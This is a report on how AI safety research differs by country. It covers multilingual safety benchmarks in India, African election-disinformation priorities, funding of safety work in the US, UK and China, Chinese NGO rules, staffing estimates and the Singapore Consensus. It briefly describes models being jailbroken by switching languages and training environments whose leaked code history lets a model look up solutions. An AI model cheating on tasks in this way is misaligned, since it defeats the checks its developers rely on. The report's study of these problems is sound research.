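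Ninety countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. A text with so many supporters mostly reflects what governments can all accept, so India's own preferences are easier to see in its choice of themes.

Indian research institutions stand out most clearly for their work on language coverage. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, launched a testing platform with the company Josh Talks AI in August 2026. It assesses how well AI systems handle Indian languages, accents and dialects, and covers safety, cultural appropriateness and legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras also co-wrote a 2025 study of bias and stereotypes in Indian contexts, which *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) cites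 in its discussion of safety gaps between languages. These projects show a strong interest, but they are not a full survey of Indian research.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) shows why language matters. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 English prompts, some harmless and others on subjects such as caste, religion, health rumours and politics. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave the resulting 6,000 prompts to ten models. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

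One prompt that asked whether Brahmins were superior to other castes led to an "unsafe" label in English and Hindi, but to "safe" or "ambiguous" ones in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. The labels matched across all the languages for only 12.8% of prompts.

That figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. If a model received its usual label nine times out of ten in each language, independently, all 12 labels would match the usual one for only 28% of prompts. A harmless answer in Tamil and a refusal in Bengali also count as a mismatch, although neither is dangerous. GPT-4o also made mistakes as a judge, and its agreement with human checkers was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The share of safe answers, which varied by more than 17% between languages, is easier to interpret.

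Pattnayak and Chowdhuri both work for Oracle in the United States, so their paper on a South Asian problem is American research. Other recent papers address the same gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents filters that catch unsafe content in Indian languages and tests them on six languages that were not in the training data. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers 16 languages and tests how models handle questions about India's digital public services. It also tests for caste bias, on the grounds that a benchmark without caste cannot measure bias in India.

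### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the 2024 Seoul declaration on AI safety alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Their signatures are policy statements and are weak evidence of how their research differs. There is slightly more evidence for Singapore, whose AI safety institute prioritizes the design of safe models and content assurance, which broadly means checking what AI systems produce, according to Vision IAS. An international list of research priorities is also named after Singapore, but it reflects the views of contributors from many countries.

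ETO counts 99 top-cited safety articles from South Korea, almost as many as from India, but does not sort them by topic. Neither these totals nor the policy statements show that any of the three countries studies a particular problem more than others do.

The same difficulty affects the popular claim that the Japanese are less afraid of AI because of a tradition of coexistence with machines, often traced to Shinto beliefs about spirits in objects and to friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy. If the tradition influenced research, Japanese papers should deal with coexistence more often than papers from elsewhere, or with loss of control less often. A count of all Japanese safety articles cannot show whether they do.

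Researchers outside Japan also study coexistence. One of the most developed proposals, for a "symbiotic society" of people and AI, comes from Zeng and colleagues, who work mainly in China. A fair test would therefore have to compare Japanese papers with both Chinese and Western ones.

Surveys could test the claim about the public more directly. The British institute asked more than a thousand people about humanlike chatbots, and most British respondents thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. If the claim about Japan is right, people there should be less concerned about both. But even a large difference in public opinion would not prove that Japanese scientists chose different problems because of it.

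### Africa

African researchers often start from harms that have already occurred, especially disinformation during elections. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from the Global Center on AI Governance, Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. It sorts risks into the same three categories as the 2025 International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society) but uses African examples.

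During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts around the time of a presidential election. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that governments will use facial recognition cameras against their opponents. These cases show that the dangers are real, but not how many votes or arrests depended on AI.

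Segun and colleagues also worry about dependence on foreign companies, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's growing role in cloud services. Their goal of digital sovereignty resembles the idea behind the Chinese phrase "independent and controllable", but China is one of the powers African countries might come to depend on.

African researchers have proposed an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum at the African Union, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states they assessed. Election disinformation is probably the problem that African researchers emphasise most compared with others, but the evidence for this is a white paper and its case studies rather than a count of publications.

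The evidence on African governments' priorities consists of policy statements. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews 35 speeches and other public statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from 13 countries. It separates near-term risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and advanced systems with harmful goals.

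All 13 strategies heavily emphasized economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six. When governments did discuss safety, they focused on near-term risks and said very little about structural ones. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," and the country's speeches scored low on safety, although its strategy scored medium to high.

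These ratings depend on the judgement of Iluobe and Selvan, who left out some statements because of language. But the broad pattern is strong enough that a few different ratings would not change it.

Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the argument that poor countries should leave AI safety until later because hospitals and electricity are more urgent. But they argue that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already present, and that today's contracts and infrastructure may be hard to reverse. They also cite Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to Africa because languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ.

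Some African researchers study extreme risks. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, and was a lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), which covers dangers up to human extinction. African governments have said almost nothing about these risks, but that doesn't reliably reflect what the continent's researchers think.

### Latin America

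Work is a prominent research topic in Latin America. The AI institute of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing worked with Argentina's Fundación Sadosky on a large survey of how generative AI affects the Brazilian labour market. *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (2025) presents the survey as a possible model for similar countries.

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares the labour behind AI in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. This work can include labelling images or rating a chatbot's answers, and developers use such ratings to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Three of the six authors worked in Argentina or Brazil and the other three in France, so the paper belongs to several national communities.

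These two projects are only weak evidence that Latin American researchers specialise in the effects of AI on workers. ETO would probably not count either project as safety research, because neither is about making an AI system behave as intended. The British institute, by contrast, plans to track changes in the labour market as a risk to society. A Latin American researcher could therefore study a recognised AI risk without appearing in a count of safety papers.

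Government policy in Latin America leans towards human rights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, which adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles for AI. Bills in Argentina and Mexico have followed the EU in setting rules according to risk. These texts show that lawmakers draw on UNESCO and the EU, but they don't show which safety problems the region's scientists choose to study.

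### Present harms and extreme risks

Critics of existential-risk research say it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. On this account, warnings of extinction increase the hype and investment around AI and make technology executives more prominent in the debate. The executives can then push for self-regulation, and present harms go unaddressed.

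Each step is open to question. Hype and investment might have grown without the warnings, and more investment need not reduce concern for present harms. Companies also have a direct interest in preventing immediate harms that could damage their brands. Rules against those harms might also reduce the risk of extinction.

Present harms can go unnoticed even when no one exaggerates the risk of extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that risk assessments rely heavily on experts in richer countries, who may not anticipate problems elsewhere. An evaluator in London who knows little about caste is unlikely to write a test for caste bias. Segun and colleagues also worry that a focus on technical safety will lead governments to overlook the social and economic effects that could hurt Africa most.

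The neglect may not follow national borders. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address racism against Black people, and concludes that the field does not aim to protect everyone. The finding depends on what counts as safety, since ETO includes work on unwanted bias while many researchers classify it as AI ethics. But the label can matter in practice if governments create safety institutes and leave discrimination to others.

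Abungu and colleagues reply that poorer countries should worry more about very capable AI because they are more vulnerable to it. They argue that such AI could damage poorer economies, make wars more destructive, entrench authoritarian governments, manipulate people on a large scale and push local cultures further aside. If developers fail to align it, it could also kill a great many people, possibly everyone.

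They give an economic explanation of how the harm could come about. Many poorer countries earn income by doing work cheaply for richer ones, including computer services and telephone sales. If AI can do that work, foreign companies may bring it home and automate it. Better robots could then replace manual workers too. The countries that build the AI would collect most of the gains, and poorer countries would lose the cheap labour advantage their growth has depended on.

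This is a good reason for poorer countries to take advanced AI seriously, but a weaker reason for research on extinction. Only the last of the six dangers requires AI to have the wrong goals. The other five are mostly larger versions of present problems, and could happen even if every system obeyed its owner. A government could accept that all five are real and still spend its whole safety budget on jobs, elections and conflict.

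Poorer countries may not want to slow the technology down either. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) considers what would happen if their governments came to see very capable AI as essential for development, a belief that could affect how the world regulates AI. Governments might also accept weak labour laws to keep data annotation cheap, at the expense of the workers whom Latin American researchers study.

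The official texts of poorer countries show little sign that extreme risks have displaced present harms. African governments rarely mention extreme risks, and the New Delhi declaration leaves them out. The complaint about displacement fits the British institute better, because it studies loss of control in depth and has no separate area for discrimination. Even there, displacement is hard to prove, because the institute recruited specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biology, many of whom might never have worked on discrimination anyway.

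Some research serves both sides of the dispute. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri warn that a user may be able to bypass a model's safeguards by switching languages. If a model is easier to misuse in Telugu than in English, Telugu speakers suffer first, but anyone with translation software could exploit the same weakness to ask for help with a weapon.

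## Who pays for safety research and who employs the researchers

American and British safety researchers can draw on company budgets, a few large donors and some government programmes. Most of the leading Chinese groups are at universities, and few donors support work outside universities, state laboratories and companies. These arrangements affect who can work on safety full time, and sometimes which problems they choose. But they don't fully explain why Chinese safety research relies on universities, because Chinese AI research in general does too.

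### Money in the United States and Britain

AI companies probably spend more on safety research than anyone else, but their accounts rarely separate it from other research. Separating the two would be hard, because an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully is doing alignment work and also improving the product.

Companies' pledges are less reliable than spending records as evidence of their support for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share.

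The largest private donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. That sum excludes its grants for AI policy and for training new researchers. Academics, companies, nonprofits and people working alone could apply.

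The British government employs scientists at its AI Security Institute and pays outside researchers through the institute's Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had awarded its first 60 grants, to teams in eight countries. Only part of the £27 million is British public money. The rest comes from other governments, foundations and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

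Safety research in the United States also draws on both public and private money. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning systems through a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

### Universities and state laboratories in China

Twenty of the 28 key frontier safety research groups listed by Concordia AI are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes points out that these figures cover published research, not funding or jobs. A professor with three doctoral students and a laboratory with thirty staff could each count as one group.

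Universities matter just as much in other areas of AI. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) summarises an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026. The index describes universities and public institutes as the "skeleton" (骨架) of the field in mainland China. Leading companies and newer laboratories also have concentrated influence there. In the United States, company researchers contribute to a wider range of work.

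The state pays for much of the research at Chinese universities. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, awards competitive grants to scientists through the institutions that employ them. One of its large programmes supports "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. ETO would count much of the explainability work as safety research, but the programme also aims to make AI more capable, so its budget would overstate what the foundation spends on safety.

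The *Profile* of Shanghai AI Lab by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the laboratory as "driving both AI safety and development". The lab's safety researchers therefore have colleagues who build large models, as they would at Google DeepMind, but their employer depends on the state.

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, started out with a much smaller research role than the British institute. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described it as mainly representing China in international discussions and not yet equipped to do significant research or testing of its own. A Chinese scientist looking for a government job in AI safety would have had better prospects at Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT.

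### Corvino's argument about independent researchers

Nick Corvino argued in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that China offers very little to safety researchers who want to work independently. According to EconoTimes's summary, he says that they have "basically no money" because few donors support them, and that few established full-time posts exist. Charities and foreign funders also face rules that favour established institutions. A company that sells safety services can survive without donations, but only if it does work that customers will pay for.

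A graduate in Hangzhou who wants to spend three years on a theory of alignment that no local professor finds promising would in practice have to persuade a professor, change the topic or take a job in industry. In California, the same graduate could ask a donor for a year's salary.

Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, visited China for two weeks in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he similarly says that China has no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector, in which a few people can persuade one wealthy patron to support an unpopular idea for a decade. He credits that sector with starting almost the entire Western field of AI safety. The people who do similar work in China are mostly professors with conventional academic careers. He spoke to them on condition of anonymity, so listeners cannot check how typical they were.

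The history of the Chinese field fits this account. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose presence at international meetings later helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject. These scientists already had positions and reputations, and did not need a patron to pay their salaries.

China has some small AI safety organisations. *Dorms for AI Safety*, a post by someone who lives in both London and Beijing, names Concordia AI, Beijing-AISI and OCASC, but says China has no central place where safety researchers gather. In July 2026 Tsinghua University launched a safety hub in Beijing. According to The Cognitive Revolution, speakers at the launch said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two shared workplaces for safety researchers. Because the hub belongs to a university, it may do little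 for people outside universities.

Other groups try to work from abroad. AI Governance Exchange's *AI safety bridge in China seed funding* asked donors to support a nonprofit that would use Singapore as neutral ground between China and the West. The founders needed money to travel to a conference in 2025 and to incorporate, because many grants are open only to legal entities. These basic needs suggest that such groups start with very little money.

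Charitable giving in China is substantial overall. *Giving China 2024*, from Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan, estimates that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in money and goods in 2023. According to EconoTimes, 14.6 billion yuan of that (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. That figure covers all sciences, and nobody has worked out how much of it reached AI safety. If only 1% did, the field would have received about $20 million, half the size of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

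The shortage is therefore more likely to be of interested donors. Companies gave 77% of donations and individuals only 22%, so researchers are less likely to find the kind of eccentric private patron Labenz describes. Companies may also prefer to fund a famous university over a small, unknown group.

Corvino is probably right that independent researchers have few options, but the effect on the whole field is harder to judge. Universities dominate Chinese AI research generally, so most safety groups would probably be at universities even if donors were more generous. The loss would be greatest for ideas that both universities and companies reject, which are hard to count because few people get to work on them.

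Corvino and ChinaTalk also have direct experience of the Western system. According to his profile at the Carnegie Endowment, where he is now a visiting researcher, Corvino joined ChinaTalk through an AI journalism fellowship. The newsletter has asked for donations in *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*. That experience is relevant, but it may also make them quicker to see a lack of donors as the main problem.

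### The Overseas NGO Law and the Charity Law

To fund a safety researcher in China, or to carry out or finance any other activity there, a foreign foundation must follow the Overseas NGO Law and either register a representative office in the country or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. According to EconoTimes, money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project.

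China's law on foreign NGOs restricts which Chinese organisations a foreign foundation can partner with, and this affects independent researchers most. Partners must be state bodies, public institutions or certain other official or registered organisations. A public university qualifies, but a start-up or an informal group of researchers does not. A Californian foundation could therefore support a laboratory at Peking University much more easily than an informal group in Shenzhen. Ordinary exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities fall under other rules, which gives universities a further advantage.

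Foreign money can still reach AI safety research. A foundation with millions to spend can hire lawyers and find a university partner. The paperwork is a bigger obstacle to a $20,000 grant, which might let one person test an idea for a few months.

China's Charity Law of 2016 governs domestic charities. A 2023 amendment added a clause stating that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The clause does not exclude AI safety, which the Party says it supports. A charity could fund work on jailbreaks without any obvious conflict, but funding a campaign to stop a state AI project would be riskier.

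Working for an established employer does not fully protect critics either. Lawfare describes how Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Lao already had a secure job at a leading university, so more philanthropy would not have prevented this.

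### How many people work on alignment

CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a Chinese AI safety community whose courses attract employees of the leading laboratories, so they could hear about staffing from them. But they do not explain how they reached the figure. They also have a reason to emphasise a shortage, since they published the estimate in an appeal for donations and investment and want to supply the laboratories with extra safety staff.

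They base their explanation for the small teams on conversations with employees. Project leaders want senior researchers to make models more capable, and many people in the companies think slowing development would cost too much. Both problems also exist outside China.

The count of safety researchers at ByteDance depends on who is included. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the new safety department in Seed, the company's research unit, will absorb the existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who work on chat. If Seed also fills its 10 advertised research posts, those recruits alone will reach the top of CMLKevin and Sun's range.

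ByteDance has a department for AI data and safety that is separate from Seed and at the same level in the company, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Counting its employees as safety staff could make the total much larger without adding any alignment researchers. The same would happen at any company if the count included the people who prepare content tests for the regulator.

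Western figures are not much more reliable. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures had left about 16. That would still be two or three times the size of a typical Chinese team in the 2026 estimate. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, his figure is more than two years old, and the two estimates may not cover the same jobs. Together, the estimates suggest that leading American companies have larger teams, but they can't establish how much larger.

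*AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a 2023 LessWrong post, put the number of people with AI safety jobs in the whole country at 10 to 20, about as low as the new estimate for two companies. It described most of them as expatriates and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that inspired much of the Western funding for AI safety. Concordia AI listed 13 key research groups in October 2023, so the post's guess must have left out most professors and students who published on safety, and is better evidence of how few people had jobs devoted to it.

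The post called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and advised safety advocates to distance themselves from it. It recommended paying researchers generously for respectable academic work, such as interpretability. Corvino's complaint three years later suggests that few donors did so, although universities have expanded the field without them.

### From the funder to the topic

Funders influence research most directly when they invite proposals. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy offered grants for benchmarks that would measure whether AI agents could carry out tasks with serious real-world consequences. One grant went to a Stanford University team for tests of hacking ability. The team built Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AI companies and government institutes later used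 it to test new models.

The donor had chosen in advance to pay for measurements of dangerous abilities, so a proposal to measure whether hiring software discriminates against older applicants would have had little chance of funding. The donor did not design the tasks or decide the results. The grant made the work easier, but the Stanford team already specialised in evaluating language models and might have built something similar with other money.

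The British Alignment Project tried to bring in people from other subjects. Its list of eligible problems draws on complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, among others. A mathematician who had never worked on AI could apply to study when a weak judge can reliably check the arguments of a much stronger system. This is a form of scalable oversight, a problem the institute had chosen, so the project widened the range of researchers while keeping them on the institute's agenda.

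In China, an official list of priorities can have a similar effect even without grants. According to Concordia AI, TC260's priority areas for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, human-like chatbots and personal information protection. Scientists help set the list alongside security officials, since Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's AI safety group.

Since TC260 published its long report on the risks of agents, companies that expect a standard on the subject have had a reason to study those risks before it arrives. They pay for the research themselves because they will have to meet the standard. This lets the state influence a company's research without spending much of its own money.

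State testing works in much the same way. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, *South China Morning Post*, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models, which will address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. ChinAI notes that CAICT also invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. Companies that want good results have a reason to assign staff to the problems in the test. The filing rules for public chatbots create a similar demand for work on forbidden content.

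Customers can steer research too. CMLKevin and Sun plan to start by checking the practice tasks that Chinese laboratories buy from outside suppliers to train their models. Some of these tasks are faulty and teach models to cheat. In two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with one of its MiMo models, the code's change history leaked information that could let a model look up a solution instead of working it out.

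This is useful safety work, since a model that learns to cheat in training may do so elsewhere. It is also easy to sell, because faulty tasks waste a laboratory's money. CMLKevin and Sun hope to move on to automated alignment research once Chinese companies and the state take the danger more seriously. Their plan illustrates Corvino's point that commercial providers have to start with the problems their customers already recognise.

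### Whether a few donors narrow the Western field

Some critics think Western safety research depends too heavily on a small circle of donors and their friends. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Its web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions reinforce one another, so newcomers looking for work there learn which problems the community considers important.

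Funding can reinforce a research community's existing priorities. A donor who worries about loss of control will tend to fund researchers who share the worry. Those researchers train students, some of whom later advise the donor on new grants. Discrimination can then receive less attention even if nobody rejects it as a subject. A researcher who needs next year's salary may also drop an unfashionable idea without being told to.

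Defenders of private funding can point out that a single donor may take risks that a committee would avoid. An episode of The Cognitive Revolution makes this case for the American system, in which donors supported work on AI risk long before most universities took it seriously. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but there is little doubt about the history. That history is a strong reply to the claim that private donors only reward popular ideas, but it is less convincing as a defence of the present situation, because concern about advanced AI is no longer unusual and new ideas may now have to compete with the ones that donors made respectable.

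Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals was fairly broad within its chosen area. It listed 21 research topics, from jailbreaks and interpretability to the theory of how models learn, and invited new approaches to aligning superintelligence. But nearly all the topics concerned the behaviour of advanced models, and none was mainly about discrimination.

The wider research literature counts against the stronger versions of the criticism. Roytburg and Miller found that about as many of the conference papers they examined used only ethics terms as used only safety terms, and American universities have produced a large share of the work on fairness. Donors interested in extreme risks have evidently not prevented other researchers from getting funding. Any narrowing of research topics is more likely among nonprofits and independent researchers, who depend most on donors.

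Having fewer private donors does not guarantee more variety, either. In the index that Caixin describes, AI research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. The index includes all AI research, so safety could be an exception. But a young professor who needs publications and a state grant also has good reasons to choose a popular subject.

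## How people and ideas move between countries

In 2019, more than a quarter of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Many people in China have since read Western essays on AI safety, and senior Chinese and American scientists now help write the same research agendas. These contacts have spread terms, worries and testing methods, but joint research on advanced models is much rarer. Political rivalry can also make a safety argument from one country sound like an attack in the other.

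### Where leading researchers train and work

The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker tracks researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. For the 2019 conference, the institute picked 175 papers at random and looked up all 675 authors, using the country of each person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29% of these authors came from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. By the 2022 conference, nearly half of the sampled authors came from China. The share working at Chinese institutions had risen to 28%, while the share at American institutions had fallen to 42%.

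The 2019 sample included 100 people with undergraduate degrees from China who were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 were still at American institutions, despite visa delays, accusations of espionage and the pandemic. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

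Most DeepSeek staff have followed a different path. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. The two studies are compatible because each started with a group likely to produce its result: Sheehan and Zhuang with people already in America, and the Hoover Institution with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models.

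Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. However, the mobility data in the same chapter measure net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. The 12-month rolling average for the United States fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can shrink because fewer people come or because more people leave, so arrivals may not have fallen as steeply as the reported percentages suggest. The United States still gains more of these people than it loses, and it has about 220,000 of them, over four times as many as India, which has the next-largest number.

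China is not on that list because the company supplying the data identifies AI talent outside China. The 89% figure is therefore a poor measure of movement between China and the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang see some signs that more top Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start, but they describe the evidence as limited.

None of these sources separates safety researchers from the much larger number of people who work on other parts of AI, so they don't show whether American safety research has also lost nine-tenths of its foreign recruits. The fall in arrivals could weaken personal ties over time, since a student who would once have met American safety researchers at Berkeley may now take a doctorate in Beijing instead. That student's papers will also count as Chinese, so some of the growth in Chinese safety publications could come from people staying at home, without any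 change in what they study.

Companies do not seem to need people trained abroad to take an interest in frontier risks. DeepSeek, whose staff mostly trained in China, paid for an outside evaluation that it could not veto. Moonshot, whose founder studied in Pittsburgh, has so far taken smaller public steps. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that safety concerns spread mainly through returning researchers.

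### Western safety essays in Chinese media

Readers in China can follow the Western debate without going abroad. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The sources discussed four essays that each predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Subject | Chinese sources |
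|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping the American lead through a huge state project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

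Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. AI Frontiers estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each reached over a million readers, and that the other two reached hundreds of thousands. Technology and finance outlets published most of the coverage. State-affiliated bodies contributed little, although The Paper, a state media outlet, covered the two most popular essays. Some of the interest had nothing to do with safety. *Situational Awareness* attracted a second wave of articles about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well.

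AI Frontiers classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay, and described the coverage as serious and sympathetic. A neutral summary shows that an editor thought the subject would interest readers, but not that the editor or readers agreed with the essay. Still, the summaries gave Chinese readers a fairly full account of why some Western researchers fear losing control of AI.

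They were less complete on politics. Only 43% of the sources, and 18% of those covering Amodei's essay, mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the original essays are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the passages on China.

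The study also suggests that these ideas could reach regulators through popular WeChat accounts such as AI Era and Synced. Each has millions of followers and summarises essays for people who work in technology, some of whom advise the government or work for companies it consults. Matt Sheehan, who studied earlier Chinese AI rules, found that academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and bring them into the drafting of regulations.

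This route is plausible, but AI Frontiers did not trace any idea along it. TC260's latest framework and some of the essays both discuss AI that improves itself, but the framework's drafters could have picked up the subject from scientific papers or from Chinese scientists such as Zheng Nanning. Interviews with drafters, or earlier drafts with comments, would be better evidence than an article's readership.

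### How scientists and a diplomat built CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest case of a foreign idea becoming a Chinese institution. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

Its founders had worked on the subject for years. In 2021 a government advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Andrew Yao helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. Fu Ying, a former diplomat, had led work on a set of AI principles by 2019 and ran a Tsinghua centre that held talks on AI with American think tanks.

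China's model for an AI safety institute came from Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which China attended, the British and American governments announced the first such institutes. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark joined a panel at a Beijing conference, and in response to his comments several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating a Chinese institute. In July, the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the Chinese institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one.

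CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose between them. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry provided it.

CnAISDA can speak for China in meetings with foreign institutes, and it gives Yao, Xue and their colleagues a more prominent position for advising the government. As of June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did, and it set no binding rules for Chinese developers. American export rules also limit some of its contacts, because BAAI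 is on a US trade blacklist.

The association's wording depends on its audience. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document it presented in Paris differs more subtly. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version proposes only early warnings (预警). A threshold is a fixed point at which somebody has to act, while a warning leaves the response open. This may be a translator's choice rather than a policy, but a foreign reader could expect a firmer commitment than the Chinese text contains.

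Singer and colleagues think that the leading figures are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the Party's support probably comes more from wanting to take part in global talks. A government that joins for diplomatic reasons still gives its worried scientists a platform, but it may lose interest when following their advice requires sacrifices.

### The Singapore Consensus

Many of the same scientists have helped write a joint list of research priorities in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of another in May 2026. Each had more than 100 participants or contributors from companies, universities, governments and nonprofits.

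| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Main research areas | Risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Leading committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Large Chinese technology companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |
| AI agents | Covered in the main text | Also the subject of a separate report with ten principles |

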